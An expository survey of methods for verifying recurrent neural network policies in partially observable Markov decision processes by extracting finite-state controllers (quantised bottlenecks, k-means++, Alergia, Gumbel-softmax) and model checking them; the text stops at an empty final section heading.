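# Verifying recurrent neural network policies for partially observable decision processes through discretisation

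## Background: partial observation, recurrent policies and what can be verified

A recurrent neural network carries a vector of numbers from one time step to the next, so its output depends on the whole sequence of inputs so far. This makes it suitable for controlling a system whose state is only partly observable, and researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) widely use recurrent networks for this purpose. Verification means proving, rather than testing, that the controlled system meets a stated requirement, for instance that a robot has at least a 0.9 probability of reaching its goal without a collision. Model checkers, the established programs for such proofs, work best on systems with finitely many states. A recurrent network is not such a system, because its memory consists of real numbers. Discretisation replaces that memory with a finite set of values,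 so that the policy and environment together form a finite system and a model checker can compute whether the requirement holds.

### Acting without seeing the state

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot navigating an office building with a correct map but poor sensors. It sometimes overshoots a turn, and a T-junction sometimes looks like an L-junction. The robot may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, without knowing which.

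To model such problems, they brought the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) from operations research into artificial intelligence. A POMDP consists of finite sets $S$ of states, $A$ of actions and $Z$ of observations, together with three functions. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The observation function $O(s',a,z)$ gives the probability of observing $z$ on arrival in $s'$ after action $a$, and the reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the expected immediate reward. The next state depends only on the current state and action, which is the Markov property. The agent receives observations but never sees the state. If it could, the model would be an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which is much easier to work with.

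What the agent can do is keep a belief, a probability distribution $b$ over the states, and revise it after each action and observation by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,z)\,\sum_{s \in S} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(z \mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

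A two-state problem from the same paper illustrates the formula. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and a reward is behind the other. The agent may open a door (+10 for the reward, −100 for the tiger) or listen (−1). Listening leaves the tiger where it is and indicates the correct side with probability 0.85. Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 for each side and hears the tiger on the left. The numerator is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 for "left" and 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 for "right", so the belief in "left" rises to 0.425 / 0.5 = 0.85. If the agent hears a second noise from the left, the numerators are 0.7225 and 0.0225, and the belief rises to about 0.97. If the second noise comes from the right instead, the numerators are equal and the belief returns to 0.5.

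The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has it, the history of actions and observations provides no further information about the present state. An optimal policy can therefore be a function of the belief alone. However, beliefs are vectors of real numbers, so even a problem with two states has a continuum of beliefs.

### Recurrent policies and finite-state controllers

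A recurrent policy, a policy computed by a recurrent neural network, does without the explicit belief. In its plainest form, as Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write it, the network performs two calculations at each step:

$$h_t = \sigma(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b_h), \qquad y_t = W_y h_t + b_y$$

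Here $x_t$ is the input, normally the latest observation and sometimes the last action as well. The hidden state $h_t$ is a vector that stores the network's memory between steps. The matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$ hold the trained weights (this $b$ is not the belief), and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. A final layer, usually a softmax, turns $y_t$ into probabilities for the actions. Practical systems use more complex update rules with gates, such as LSTM and GRU units, but they still consist of a memory update and an action rule.

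Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argue that training on observation sequences leads the network's hidden state to track the belief indirectly, even though the network isn't programmed to compute it. If the task has stages, the hidden state also has to record which stage the agent has reached. The network doesn't store the two kinds of information separately, so when the policy goes wrong, it is hard to tell whether it lost track of the belief or the stage.

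The hidden state can also be a wasteful summary, because it can differ between histories that give the same belief. For example, a network for the tiger problem could have one hidden unit with hand-set weights, $h_t = \tanh(x_t + 0.5\,h_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is +1 for a noise on the left and −1 for one on the right, and $h_0 = 0$. Hearing left then right gives $h_2 \approx -0.55$ and hearing right then left gives $+0.55$, although the belief is 0.5 in both cases. With these weights, no two sequences of the same length share a hidden state, so ten rounds of listening can produce 1,024 different hidden states but only eleven beliefs. A trained network need not behave exactly this way, but its construction does not prevent it.

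A finite-state controller, or controller for short, is a policy whose memory has finitely many values. Carr and colleagues define it by four things:

- a finite set $N$ of memory nodes;
- an initial node $n_I$;
- an action rule $\alpha(n,z)$, which gives a distribution over actions for the current node and observation;
- an update rule $\delta(n,z,a)$, which gives the next node, or a distribution over next nodes.

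*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, except that its update rule ignores the chosen action. The controller and the network both have a memory update and an action rule, but the controller's memory is an element of $N$, while the network's is a vector of $d$ real numbers (an element of $\mathbb{R}^d$).

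Adding one node to a controller can be enough to meet a requirement. Carr and colleagues give a five-state POMDP in which the agent starts in one of three states that all produce the observation "blue" and has to reach a goal state with probability at least 0.9. A controller with a single node that always chooses "up" reaches the goal with probability 1/3. A controller with two nodes can meet the requirement by alternating between "up" in one node and "down" in the other.

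For the tiger problem with discounted rewards, the optimal policy is a small controller. Kaelbling and colleagues computed it using the continuous belief space. The agent listens until it has heard two more noises from one side than the other, then opens the opposite door, so it only needs to remember a counter from −2 to +2. When they lowered the accuracy of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the required difference rose from two to five. The size of an optimal controller has no known bound in terms of the size of the problem. For some POMDPs, no finite memory is enough to act optimally, so a finite controller can only approximate the best policy.

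### What one can ask of a policy

A property is the requirement to be checked. The simplest kind is reachability, which concerns whether the system ever enters a certain set of states, and with what probability. For example, "the probability that the robot ever falls down the stairs is at most 0.1" is written $P_{\leq 0.1}(\lozenge\, \mathit{stairs})$, where the diamond means "eventually". An expected-reward property bounds the expected total accumulated up to a target, for example "the robot uses at most 50 units of energy on average before it reaches the charging dock". For this total to make sense, the robot should reach the dock with probability 1.

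Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses requirements about the order of events. Its formulas combine labels that a state either has or lacks, such as "at the dock", using "and", "not" and operators on time. "Always" ($\square$) means that something holds at every step, such as the gripper staying closed. "Eventually" ($\lozenge$) means that it holds at some step, such as the parcel arriving. "Until" ($\mathsf{U}$) joins two conditions, so "no collision until the goal" requires the robot to reach the goal and to avoid obstacles all the way there. "Next" refers to the following step. Operators can be nested, as in the formula $\square(\lozenge A \wedge (A \rightarrow \lozenge B))$, which Carr and colleagues use. It describes a patrol in which the agent must keep returning to place $A$ and, after each visit, must at some point go on to $B$. Adding a probability threshold in front, as in $P_{\geq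 0.9}(\neg \mathit{collision}\ \mathsf{U}\ \mathit{goal})$, turns a formula into a property that a policy in a POMDP either satisfies or violates.

These properties are not discounted, whereas much of reinforcement learning multiplies rewards $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) objects to discounting in safety analysis because it understates the probability of reaching a bad state after many steps. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a crash at step 100 counts for about 0.6 per cent of a crash now, so a policy that always crashes at step 100 can look safe.

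### Why the network resists checking

Once training has fixed the weights, no choices remain. At each step, the network gives the action probabilities, the model gives the probabilities of the next state and observation, and the update rule gives the next hidden state. The pair (model state, hidden state) therefore evolves as a Markov chain, meaning that the current pair alone determines the probabilities of the next. In principle, the property has a definite answer on this chain.

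The hidden state ranges over a continuum. Only a countable part of it is reachable from a fixed starting vector, since each step has finitely many possible actions and observations; Bork and colleagues make the same remark about beliefs. But that part can still be infinite, in which case a model checker that lists the states one by one would never finish. On real hardware, limited precision makes the number of hidden states finite, but for 64 units at 32 bits each it is up to $2^{2048}$, which is too many to list. Hudák and colleagues therefore estimate the network's value, the probability or expected reward it achieves in the model, by simulation, whereas they calculate a controller's value exactly. The estimate has a sampling error, and simulation can miss a rare failure altogether.

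Most tools for verifying neural networks address a narrower problem than verifying a policy's behaviour over time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls the most mature group step-wise. A step-wise tool takes a set of possible inputs, such as all lidar readings close to "obstacle straight ahead", and proves that the network never outputs "forward" for any of them. It needs no model of the environment, but it proves nothing about what happens over a hundred steps, when small errors compound. A recurrent network's output also depends on its hidden state, so someone must specify which hidden states to consider.

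One way to include the memory is unrolling, which copies the network once per time step and treats the copies as a single network without recurrence. This fixes the horizon. According to Carr and colleagues, the solvers that check the unrolled network take time exponential in the number of units and depend on a particular activation function, which rules out LSTM memory. Another way is to enclose the hidden states in a box of intervals and check the whole box. The box generally contains vectors that no actual history would produce, so the tool may report a violation that can never occur. Marzari and Marchesini argue that computing the exact share of hidden states reachable by real histories that lead to a bad action is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Their result does not rule out approximation. Even so, Marzari and colleagues list recurrent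 policies among the field's open challenges in 2026.

A better-known negative result concerns a different problem, finding the best policy for a POMDP, which is undecidable for the properties that matter here. No algorithm can determine, for every POMDP and every threshold, whether some policy reaches the target with a probability above the threshold. Even approximating the best probability is impossible in general. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, recall that no algorithm can reliably tell a POMDP whose best reachability probability exceeds 2/3 from one where it lies below 1/3. For an MDP, where the agent sees the state, the same quantity takes only polynomial time to compute.

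Some closely related problems are solvable. With a fixed finite horizon, deciding whether a policy can collect a given total reward is PSPACE-complete, so it is hard but decidable. With discounting, an algorithm can approximate the best value to any desired accuracy, because late rewards contribute little. It is also decidable whether some policy reaches the target with probability exactly 1. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that approximation is possible for a special class of POMDPs in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. This class includes the version of the tiger problem that ends when a door opens.

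All these results concern a search over infinitely many policies. Checking one given controller involves no search, and for a finite chain it requires only solving equations. The undecidability limits what anyone can guarantee about the outcome of a search. Carr and colleagues state that their method, which trains a network and extracts a controller from it, may fail to find a satisfactory controller even where one exists. When it does find one, the verdict on that controller is sound.

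### Two things to discretise, and the model both need

This literature uses discretisation in two places, for different purposes. The first is the policy's memory. Discretising the memory, which is called extraction, produces a controller that imitates one particular network, and a model checker can compute how that controller behaves. The resulting proof holds for the controller, but as Carr and colleagues note, the guarantees do not carry over directly to the original network.

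One can also discretise the belief space, replacing the continuum of beliefs with finitely many representative ones. This involves no trained network and yields bounds on what any policy could achieve from observations alone. Bork and colleagues want such bounds for adversaries, for instance to show that no intruder who relies on observations will reach a protected site with more than a given probability. In their nine-state example, the best policy without memory reaches the target state with probability 37/64, or about 0.58. A policy that treats its first step differently from the rest does so with probability about 0.64. Evaluating policies one at a time could keep turning up higher probabilities without ever establishing an upper limit. Bounding all policies at once shows that 0.65 is attainable and 0.7 is not. The model checkers PRISM and Storm both compute such bounds, but Fijalkow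 and colleagues point out that the upper and lower bounds are not guaranteed to meet in general.

A bound on all observation-based policies also covers the original network, since the network is one of them. If no policy can exceed a 10 per cent risk, the network cannot either, and there is no need to extract anything from it. Such a bound seldom helps with a task like collision avoidance, where some policy can always steer into the wall. In that case the property depends on how the particular policy behaves, so the network's memory has to be discretised.

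Either way, the calculation needs a known, finite model of the environment that specifies every transition and observation probability. In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020), which presents an earlier version of their method, Carr, Jansen and Topcu stress that an extracted controller alone is not enough to prove anything meaningful. For example, a rule such as "in node 3, on seeing a corridor, turn left" can't be classed as safe or unsafe without a model of what lies to the left.

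Hudák and colleagues train a network even though the model is known, because training scales better than solving the model directly. They observe that a belief update takes time quadratic in the number of states and that the number of possible beliefs grows exponentially with the horizon, so solvers that work through the beliefs run out of time or memory on large problems. Training needs only simulated runs, which the model can generate in bulk. They therefore use the model only as a simulator while searching for a policy, and use the full model afterwards for the proof.

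Outside such benchmarks, a complete model is a strong assumption. Marzari and colleagues list this among the whole field's unsolved problems, since most methods assume that the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, while real systems drift and suffer disturbances that the model omits. Hudák and colleagues relax the assumption somewhat with what they call a hidden-model POMDP, a finite set of POMDPs that share their states, actions and observations but differ in their probabilities and rewards. They judge a controller by its worst value over the set, so the guarantee holds even if the user is wrong about which model is correct, provided that the correct one is in the set.

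## Turning the hidden state into finitely many memory nodes

A trained network already has an action rule and an update rule, but no memory nodes. Extracting nodes requires deciding which hidden states, or which histories, will share a node, and then filling in a table that gives the next node for every node and observation. Filling in the table is at least as hard as choosing the nodes.

The one-unit tiger network of the previous section, $h_t = \tanh(x_t + 0.5\,h_{t-1})$, shows what a discretisation can lose. A crude discretisation rounds the hidden state to −1, 0 or 1. The hidden state is 0.76 after one noise on the left, 0.88 after two, and 0.55 after a noise on the right followed by one on the left. All three round to 1. Once the agent has heard a noise, the hidden state always stays at least 0.5 away from zero, so the rounded value records only the side of the latest noise. A controller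 with these nodes can't distinguish a belief of 0.97 in "left" from a belief of 0.5. Cutting the range at −0.7, 0 and 0.7 gives four nodes, which in effect record the last two noises (a single noise at the start counts as two). These nodes are better than the rounded values but still fall short of the counter that the optimal policy uses.

### Memory written by hand

Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, did not discretise the hidden state at all. They began with memoryless policies that randomise their actions, since randomness can partly replace memory: an agent that can't tell two places apart can mix the actions that suit each. Where this fell short, they designed the nodes and the update rule themselves and left only the action rule to the network. The procedure has four steps:

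1. Choose an update rule from knowledge of the problem. In their example, the controller moves on to the next node when an observation repeats. Other rules follow the stages of a temporal-logic requirement.
2. Combine the POMDP with this rule into a larger POMDP, whose states are pairs of model state and node.
3. Train the network on sequences of observations, nodes and actions from the larger POMDP.
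4. Feed the network every combination of observation and node, and store the action distribution that it returns.

The designer defines the update for every case, so the table has no gaps, and a person can explain what each node means. But the designer has to know in advance what is worth remembering. Even the simple rule about repeated observations depends on the whole history, so it is a function of the current node only if the nodes record which observations have occurred.

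The last step also discards whatever the network had stored in its hidden state. The network can return different outputs for the same input, and Carr and colleagues keep the first prediction, although they mention that one could average several. In their 2020 paper, they described the earlier method's memory as handcrafted and replaced it with an extraction that follows the network's memory.

### The quantised bottleneck

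The replacement came from work on interpreting policies. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, suspected that the continuous memory of many networks really keeps track of a few discrete facts, and they looked for a way to expose them. Their tool is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck. In their version the middle layer can take only finitely many values:

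$$b(x) = D(\mathrm{quantize}(E(x)))$$

The encoder $E$ turns a hidden state $x$ into $B$ numbers between −1 and 1. The quantiser rounds each to −1, 0 or 1, and the decoder $D$ reconstructs the hidden state from the rounded numbers. The list of $B$ rounded numbers is the code of the hidden state. There are $3^B$ possible codes, or 81 for $B = 4$, 6,561 for $B = 8$ and about $3.4 \times 10^{30}$ for $B = 64$.

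The usual function for producing numbers between −1 and 1 is tanh, but it is steep around zero, so few inputs end up rounding to 0. Koul and colleagues therefore use

$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x),$$

which has slope zero at $x = 0$. With rounding to the nearest whole number, inputs between about −0.8 and 0.8 give 0, whereas with tanh the range is only about −0.55 to 0.55.

Rounding makes the encoder hard to train. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. A small change in the input of a rounding step usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the encoder learns nothing. The straight-through gradient avoids this problem by rounding in the forward calculation but treating the rounding step in the backward calculation as if it had passed its input on unchanged. Suppose an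 encoder unit produces 0.7, which rounds to 1, and the error would fall if the rounded value were lower. The true gradient at 0.7 is zero, but the straight-through gradient pushes the 0.7 down, and after enough updates it drops below 0.5 and rounds to 0. The straight-through gradient is wrong at every step, but Koul and colleagues found it effective in practice.

The complete extraction then runs as follows:

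1. Run the trained network in its environment and record its hidden states, together with its observation features (the numbers that it computes from a raw image).
2. Train one autoencoder on the hidden states and another on the observation features, so that each reproduces its input as accurately as possible.
3. Insert both into the network. The hidden-state autoencoder goes between the output of the recurrent layer and its input at the next step, so that all memory has to pass through the code.
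4. If performance drops, train the modified network further to match the original's action probabilities. This was much more stable than training it to match only the chosen actions.
5. Run the modified network and record the old code, the observation code, the new code and the action at every step. The $p$ different hidden-state codes in the recording become nodes, the $q$ different observation codes become input symbols, and the recorded transitions fill a table with $p$ rows and $q$ columns.
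6. Merge nodes that behave alike, using a standard minimisation algorithm.

The result is a Moore machine, a finite-state machine with a fixed output for each state, in this case an action.

Koul and colleagues first tested the method in three small environments they had built, where they knew the right answer. Each environment has four hidden modes, and the agent has to choose the action that matches the current mode. The first requires no memory, the second requires only an internal counter, and the third requires both memory and observations. They extracted machines with four combinations of bottleneck widths in each environment. After minimisation, eleven of the twelve machines were the smallest correct ones. The exception, in the third environment, had four units in each bottleneck and reached 98 per cent accuracy with 50 nodes instead of 10. Each of its bottlenecks worked perfectly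 when inserted alone, so the errors of the two had combined.

A network usually visits only a tiny fraction of the $3^B$ possible codes. A Pong network with a 64-unit bottleneck visited 380 codes, which minimisation reduced to four nodes, and a Freeway network visited only one, because its policy was to go up at every step. However, the number of visited codes is a poor measure of how much memory a task needs. In a test on recognising simple patterns in binary strings, widening the bottleneck from 8 to 16 units raised the number of visited codes from 100 to 518 for one pattern, but the minimised machine had 12 nodes with 8 units and 11 with 16. For another pattern, the 8-unit bottleneck was too narrow and gave 115 nodes after minimisation and 96 per cent accuracy, whereas 16 units gave four nodes and no errors.

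### Fitting the bottleneck to a POMDP

Carr and colleagues changed the method so that a model checker could use the result. Since a POMDP has finitely many observations, they dropped the observation autoencoder. They also let the next node depend on the action. Each recorded item therefore consists of a code, an action, the following observation and the next code, and the update table has one row per node and one column per pair of observation and action. They replaced the single action per node with a distribution over actions, $\alpha(n,z)$, which they obtain by querying the softmax layer for each node and observation. As in the original method, only visited codes become nodes.

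In the 2021 paper by Carr and colleagues, $B_h$ stands for two quantities. In the description of the network, it is the width of the bottleneck, so there are up to $3^{B_h}$ codes. In the diagrams of the extraction and refinement loop, it is the number of memory nodes, which the loop raises by one at a time. Depending on the meaning, an increase from 3 to 4 either raises the number of possible codes from 27 to 81 or adds a single node. The 2020 paper by Carr and colleagues is closer to the first meaning, since it describes $B_h$ as a number of neurons that bounds the number of nodes. Anyone who repeats the experiments should report the number of nodes in the extracted controller, which is unambiguous.

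### Blanks and conflicts in a recorded table

A table built from recorded runs contains only what happened in those runs. This matters little for understanding typical behaviour, but a model checker follows every transition with positive probability. If it reaches a pair of node and observation that is missing from the table, the Markov chain is undefined from there on.

Blanks are normal in large problems. Hudák and colleagues' benchmark evade, a pursuit game, has about 158,000 observations and seven actions. For a controller with only three nodes, a table in Carr and colleagues' format would have 3.3 million entries. The recordings that Hudák and colleagues use for extraction contain about a million steps, so they could not fill the table even if every step were different. Many of the entries describe situations that cannot arise, but a recording does not show which ones. A fixed rule,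 such as "stay in the same node", can fill the blanks, but the model checker's verdict then applies to the controller with that rule included.

A table can also receive two different entries for the same cell. In the tiger network, suppose one node covers hidden states from 0 to 0.875 and another covers everything above. A single noise on the left gives 0.76, and a noise on the right followed by one on the left gives 0.55, so both histories lead to the lower node. After one more noise on the left, the hidden states are 0.881 and 0.855. The first history moves to the upper node and the second stays in the lower one, although both started from the same node and received the same observation.

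Conflicts arise when some continuous memory bypasses the nodes. None can occur in the arrangement of Koul and colleagues, where all memory passes through the code, so the code and the input together determine the next code. Carr and colleagues insert the bottleneck directly before the softmax layer. If the recurrent layer keeps using the unrounded hidden state, or has a separate memory cell as an LSTM does, two histories with the same code can later lead to different codes. Carr and colleagues mention such conflicts and suggest either making the update random, with probabilities estimated by sampling each transition several times, or adding nodes so that the histories no longer share one. They prefer adding nodes, and argue that the benefit of extra memory plateaus too soon to justify the sampling that a random update needs.

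Random updates also make the controller imitate the network less closely. In the tiger example, a controller that moves to the upper node with probability 0.5 would be right on average if the two histories were equally common in the recording. In any particular run, though, the network's move depends on what the agent heard earlier, and the controller replaces this dependence with a random choice. The controller is still valid, and a model checker can evaluate it exactly.

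Blanks also affect minimisation. Koul and colleagues used Paull and Unger's 1959 algorithm for machines with incomplete tables. It can merge two nodes if their entries agree wherever both have one. The merged node inherits the entries of both, so the smaller machine reproduces all the recorded transitions but also has transitions that were never observed.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, compared machines before and after minimisation. The score stayed the same in seven Atari games but fell in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task. One Lunar Lander machine shrank from 1,426 nodes to 41 and its score fell from 180 to 165, while another shrank from 1,389 nodes to 19 and its score fell from 205 to 147. The results probably differ because their Atari games are deterministic, so a policy that repeats its actions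 never leaves the recorded path, while a landing can take a course that is not in the recording. Their machine for Boxing supports this explanation. It had 1,274 nodes and 1,270 observation codes, but the next node never depended on the observation. A full transition table for this machine would have about 1.6 million entries, and the recording of such a game fills only a tiny part of it.

For verification, it is therefore safer to complete the table before minimising it, since merging nodes that behave identically in a complete table does not change the policy. Danesh and colleagues avoided minimised machines because they found that a single node could cover game situations that look entirely different to a person, which made it very hard to say what the node was for. That difficulty doesn't weaken a proof, but it makes a failed check harder to understand.

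### Computing the table from the network

Computing each entry instead of waiting for it to occur avoids blanks. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024) do this in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* for POMDPs whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals. They choose one representative hidden state for each node, such as the decoder's output for a code. They feed it into the network's update function with each possible observation in turn, and find which node the resulting hidden state belongs to. That node becomes the table entry, and the softmax layer, applied to the same hidden state, gives the action distribution. The network's initial hidden state determines the initial node. Finally, they delete the nodes that the controller can never reach.

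Each cell of the table now receives exactly one calculation, so the table is complete and free of conflicts. The drawback is that a single hidden state represents all the others in its node. In the tiger example, the mean of 0.76 and 0.55 is about 0.66. If this value represents the lower node, another noise on the left gives 0.869, which is still below 0.875. The controller would stay in the lower node however many noises came from the left, whereas the network moves to the upper node after two. The upper node is then unreachable, so the final clean-up removes it.

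This error disappears if all the network's memory passes through the bottleneck, because the decoded code is then the exact hidden state with which the modified network continues, not just a typical one. Starting from the initial code and trying every observation at each code reached would give the exact table for all reachable codes. A proof about that controller would also hold for the modified network, apart from rounding error, but not for the original network. The number of reachable codes could be very large, since the only general limit is $3^B$.

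Galesloot and colleagues compared three ways of defining the nodes. In two of them, they trained a bottleneck, either after the network or together with it. The third was k-means++, a standard clustering algorithm that chooses $k$ centres and assigns each recorded hidden state to the nearest one, to keep the variation within clusters small. They tested all three on an aircraft collision-avoidance problem and three grid worlds with moving opponents, using 20 random seeds. K-means++ gave the best results overall. Training the bottleneck together with the network sometimes gave better results than training it afterwards, but was less stable.

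K-means++ also lets the user choose the number of nodes directly, and the main experiments use up to nine. Its weakness is that it groups hidden states by distance rather than by whether they lead to the same actions. In the tiger network, it would tend to separate the hidden states for left-then-right and right-then-left, which are far apart although the belief is the same. Hidden states can also be close together but lead to different decisions. Galesloot and colleagues describe how best to extract a finite machine from a recurrent network as an open problem.

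### Merging histories by behaviour

Alergia, an algorithm for learning automata from samples, uses only the policy's behaviour, not its hidden state. Hudák and colleagues use it as one of two extraction methods in Lexpop, their framework for training a network and turning it into a verified controller. They run the trained network in 256 parallel simulations of the model, each 4,001 steps long, and record the observations and actions.

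Alergia first arranges the recorded runs in a prefix tree. The root stands for the empty history, and each step down adds an observation and an action. Runs that begin the same way share a path until they diverge, and each point in the tree stores how often the network chose each action there. Alergia then merges points with compatible futures. Two points are compatible if their recorded action frequencies do not differ significantly, both at the points themselves and after every continuation they share. The points that remain are the memory nodes. For each node and observation, Alergia uses the pooled counts to estimate a joint distribution over the next action and the next node.

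Hudák and colleagues use a chi-squared test to decide whether two sets of frequencies differ. The test compares the observed counts with those expected if both sets came from the same distribution. Suppose that, on seeing a corridor, the network turned left 60 times out of 100 after one history and 45 times out of 100 after another. The test statistic is about 4.5, above the conventional 5 per cent threshold of 3.84, so Alergia would keep the histories separate. If the counts were 12 out of 20 and 9 out of 20, the proportions would be the same but the statistic would be only 0.9, and Alergia would merge the histories. Alergia therefore tends to merge histories with little data, whether or not the network responds to them in the same way. Earlier versions of Alergia used a test based on Hoeffding bounds. Hudák and colleagues found that the chi-squared test distinguishes nodes better but produces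 slightly larger controllers.

The method works for policies of any architecture, and it can merge histories whose hidden states are far apart. For example, if the tiger network acts the same way after left-then-right as after right-then-left, and continues to do so, Alergia can assign both histories to the same node.

It also comes with a convergence result. If a finite controller underlies the network's behaviour, the extracted controller converges to it as the amount of data grows, up to the names of the nodes. This is a strong condition, because a network with real-valued memory may behave in infinitely many ways. The result also holds only in the limit, so it gives no guarantee for a fixed amount of data, such as a million steps.

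In practice, the user has little control over the size of the result. On seven benchmarks, the average number of nodes ranged from 4 to 20. The algorithm also works poorly when there are many observations and actions, because the tree then branches so widely that few histories occur often enough for a meaningful test.

### A network built around its nodes

The other extraction method in Lexpop trains a new network that already has the structure of a controller. Hudák and colleagues designed it to avoid three faults they see in the quantised bottleneck: the number of possible codes grows exponentially with the width, the memory updates cannot be random, and the straight-through gradient is biased. Each unit of the new bottleneck stands for one node, so ten units give at most ten nodes instead of $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ codes. The user sets the number of units in advance.

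At each step the network receives an observation and the current node, written as a list with a 1 for that node and 0s elsewhere. It computes a distribution over actions and a score $p_i$ for each possible next node $i$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A controller would draw the next node from these probabilities, but during training a random draw blocks the gradient, just as rounding does.

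The Gumbel-softmax method replaces the draw with a smooth approximation. It rests on a known fact about random numbers. If one adds independent noise $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$ to each score, with $u_i$ uniform between 0 and 1, and then picks the node with the highest total, each node comes out exactly as often as the softmax probabilities require. Picking the highest total is still an abrupt operation, so the method uses another softmax instead:

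$$y = \mathrm{softmax}\big((p+g)/\tau\big)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close $y$ is to selecting a single node. Take three nodes with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and noise values of 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3. The second node has the highest total of log-probability and noise. At $\tau = 1$ the result is (0.44, 0.51, 0.04), a blend of the nodes, while at $\tau = 0.1$ it is (0.19, 0.81, 0.00). Hudák and colleagues lower the temperature gradually, so the network starts with blended memory, which is easy to train, and ends with nearly a single node. For any positive temperature, the gradient is a true derivative of the calculation the network performs, but that calculation only approximates the random draw in the final controller.

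The new network learns to imitate the original network from a record of its observations and actions. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the recorded actions are under the new network's predictions. To keep the use of memory low, the new network is larger than the original, so that it can encode as much of the policy as possible without memory. Training also switches off some of the recurrent connections at random, so that the network does not rely on them too heavily.

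Once training is over, the controller follows from four steps for every node $n$ and observation $z$:

1. Write $n$ as a list with a single 1.
2. Pass this list and $z$ through the recurrent part of the network, which gives a distribution over actions and a new hidden state.
3. Pass the hidden state through the layer that scores the nodes, which gives a distribution over next nodes.
4. Store the action distribution in the controller's action rule and the node distribution in its update rule.

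As in the method of Galesloot and colleagues, this fills every cell of the table, and a final step removes the unreachable nodes. Here, though, each node is itself a list with a single 1, so it doesn't need an average to represent a group of hidden states. A small mismatch remains because the network was trained on blended memory, while the controller uses single nodes.

Hudák and colleagues allowed three nodes for all their single-model benchmarks and up to ten for larger problems in which the controller has to work across a set of models. Their method has no convergence guarantee comparable to Alergia's. If the limit is too low, training still produces a controller, and only a comparison with the original network or a failed check reveals the problem.

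Training a network with discrete memory from the start has not worked well, although it would be simpler because it skips the extraction. Hudák and colleagues tried to train the Gumbel-softmax network directly by reinforcement learning and found that the discrete memory hampered exploration and slowed training considerably. Koul and colleagues had the same problem with the bottleneck and never managed to train a good Atari player with discrete memory from scratch.

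### Histories that the sample misses

All these methods except the handwritten update rule use recorded runs to choose the nodes, even if they compute the table entries afterwards. A history that occurs in one run out of 10,000 has a probability of about 0.82 of being absent from a sample of 2,000 runs. If it is absent, the autoencoder is not trained to reconstruct the history's hidden states accurately, k-means++ places no centre near them, and Alergia's tree has no branch for the history. The Gumbel-softmax network still produces an entry, but extrapolates it from other histories.

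Koul and colleagues encountered this in Breakout, a game in which the player clears a wall of bricks with a ball. After clearing the first wall, the player has to press the fire button to continue. This situation is so rare that the bottleneck reconstructed it badly, and the discretised network waited until the game timed out. This happened even though they had already made the training data more varied by having the recorded policy, after a random number of steps, take a random action 30 per cent of the time.

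A known model allows more direct ways to reach rare situations. For their handwritten controllers, Carr and colleagues started the training runs from states drawn uniformly from the whole model, so that unlikely states appeared as often as likely ones. The disadvantage is that the network has to act without the history that would normally have led to the starting state.

A gap in the sample may cause the controller to miss its requirement in a situation that the original network would have handled. It does not make a proof unsound, because the model checker examines rare branches with their correct probabilities, even if no recorded run took them, and counts any failure there against the controller.

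The recorded policy may also differ slightly from the trained one. In many of Hudák and colleagues' benchmarks, some actions are illegal in some states. During training, the simulator replaced an illegal choice with a random legal one, and the network received no signal that this had happened. For the extraction, they removed illegal actions from the network's options before each choice, so the controller imitates the network with this restriction. The change made the extraction more stable but slightly affected performance.

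### Choosing a method

The published comparisons cover only pairs or small groups of methods. Galesloot and colleagues favour k-means++ over both versions of the bottleneck. Hudák and colleagues compare Alergia with the Gumbel-softmax network on seven single-model benchmarks, using the same trained networks and recordings. The Gumbel-softmax controllers had three nodes each, fewer than Alergia's on every benchmark, and Alergia never achieved a significantly better value. Hudák and colleagues could not get the system of Carr and colleagues to run, so their experiments do not compare the Gumbel-softmax network with a bottleneck.

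On this evidence, the Gumbel-softmax network is a sensible first choice when the aim is a verified controller, because it gives a complete table and lets the user keep the number of nodes small. K-means++ is simpler and needs no second network, but it requires access to the hidden states. Alergia suits problems with few observations and actions, especially if the user doesn't know how many nodes to allow. The quantised bottleneck has an advantage when the user wants to keep using a neural network, since the modified network can itself be the finite policy that the model checker examines. A handwritten update rule is still reasonable for a task with obvious stages, such as patrolling between two places, if a person can list everything the agent needs to remember.

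## Building the Markov chain and computing the answer

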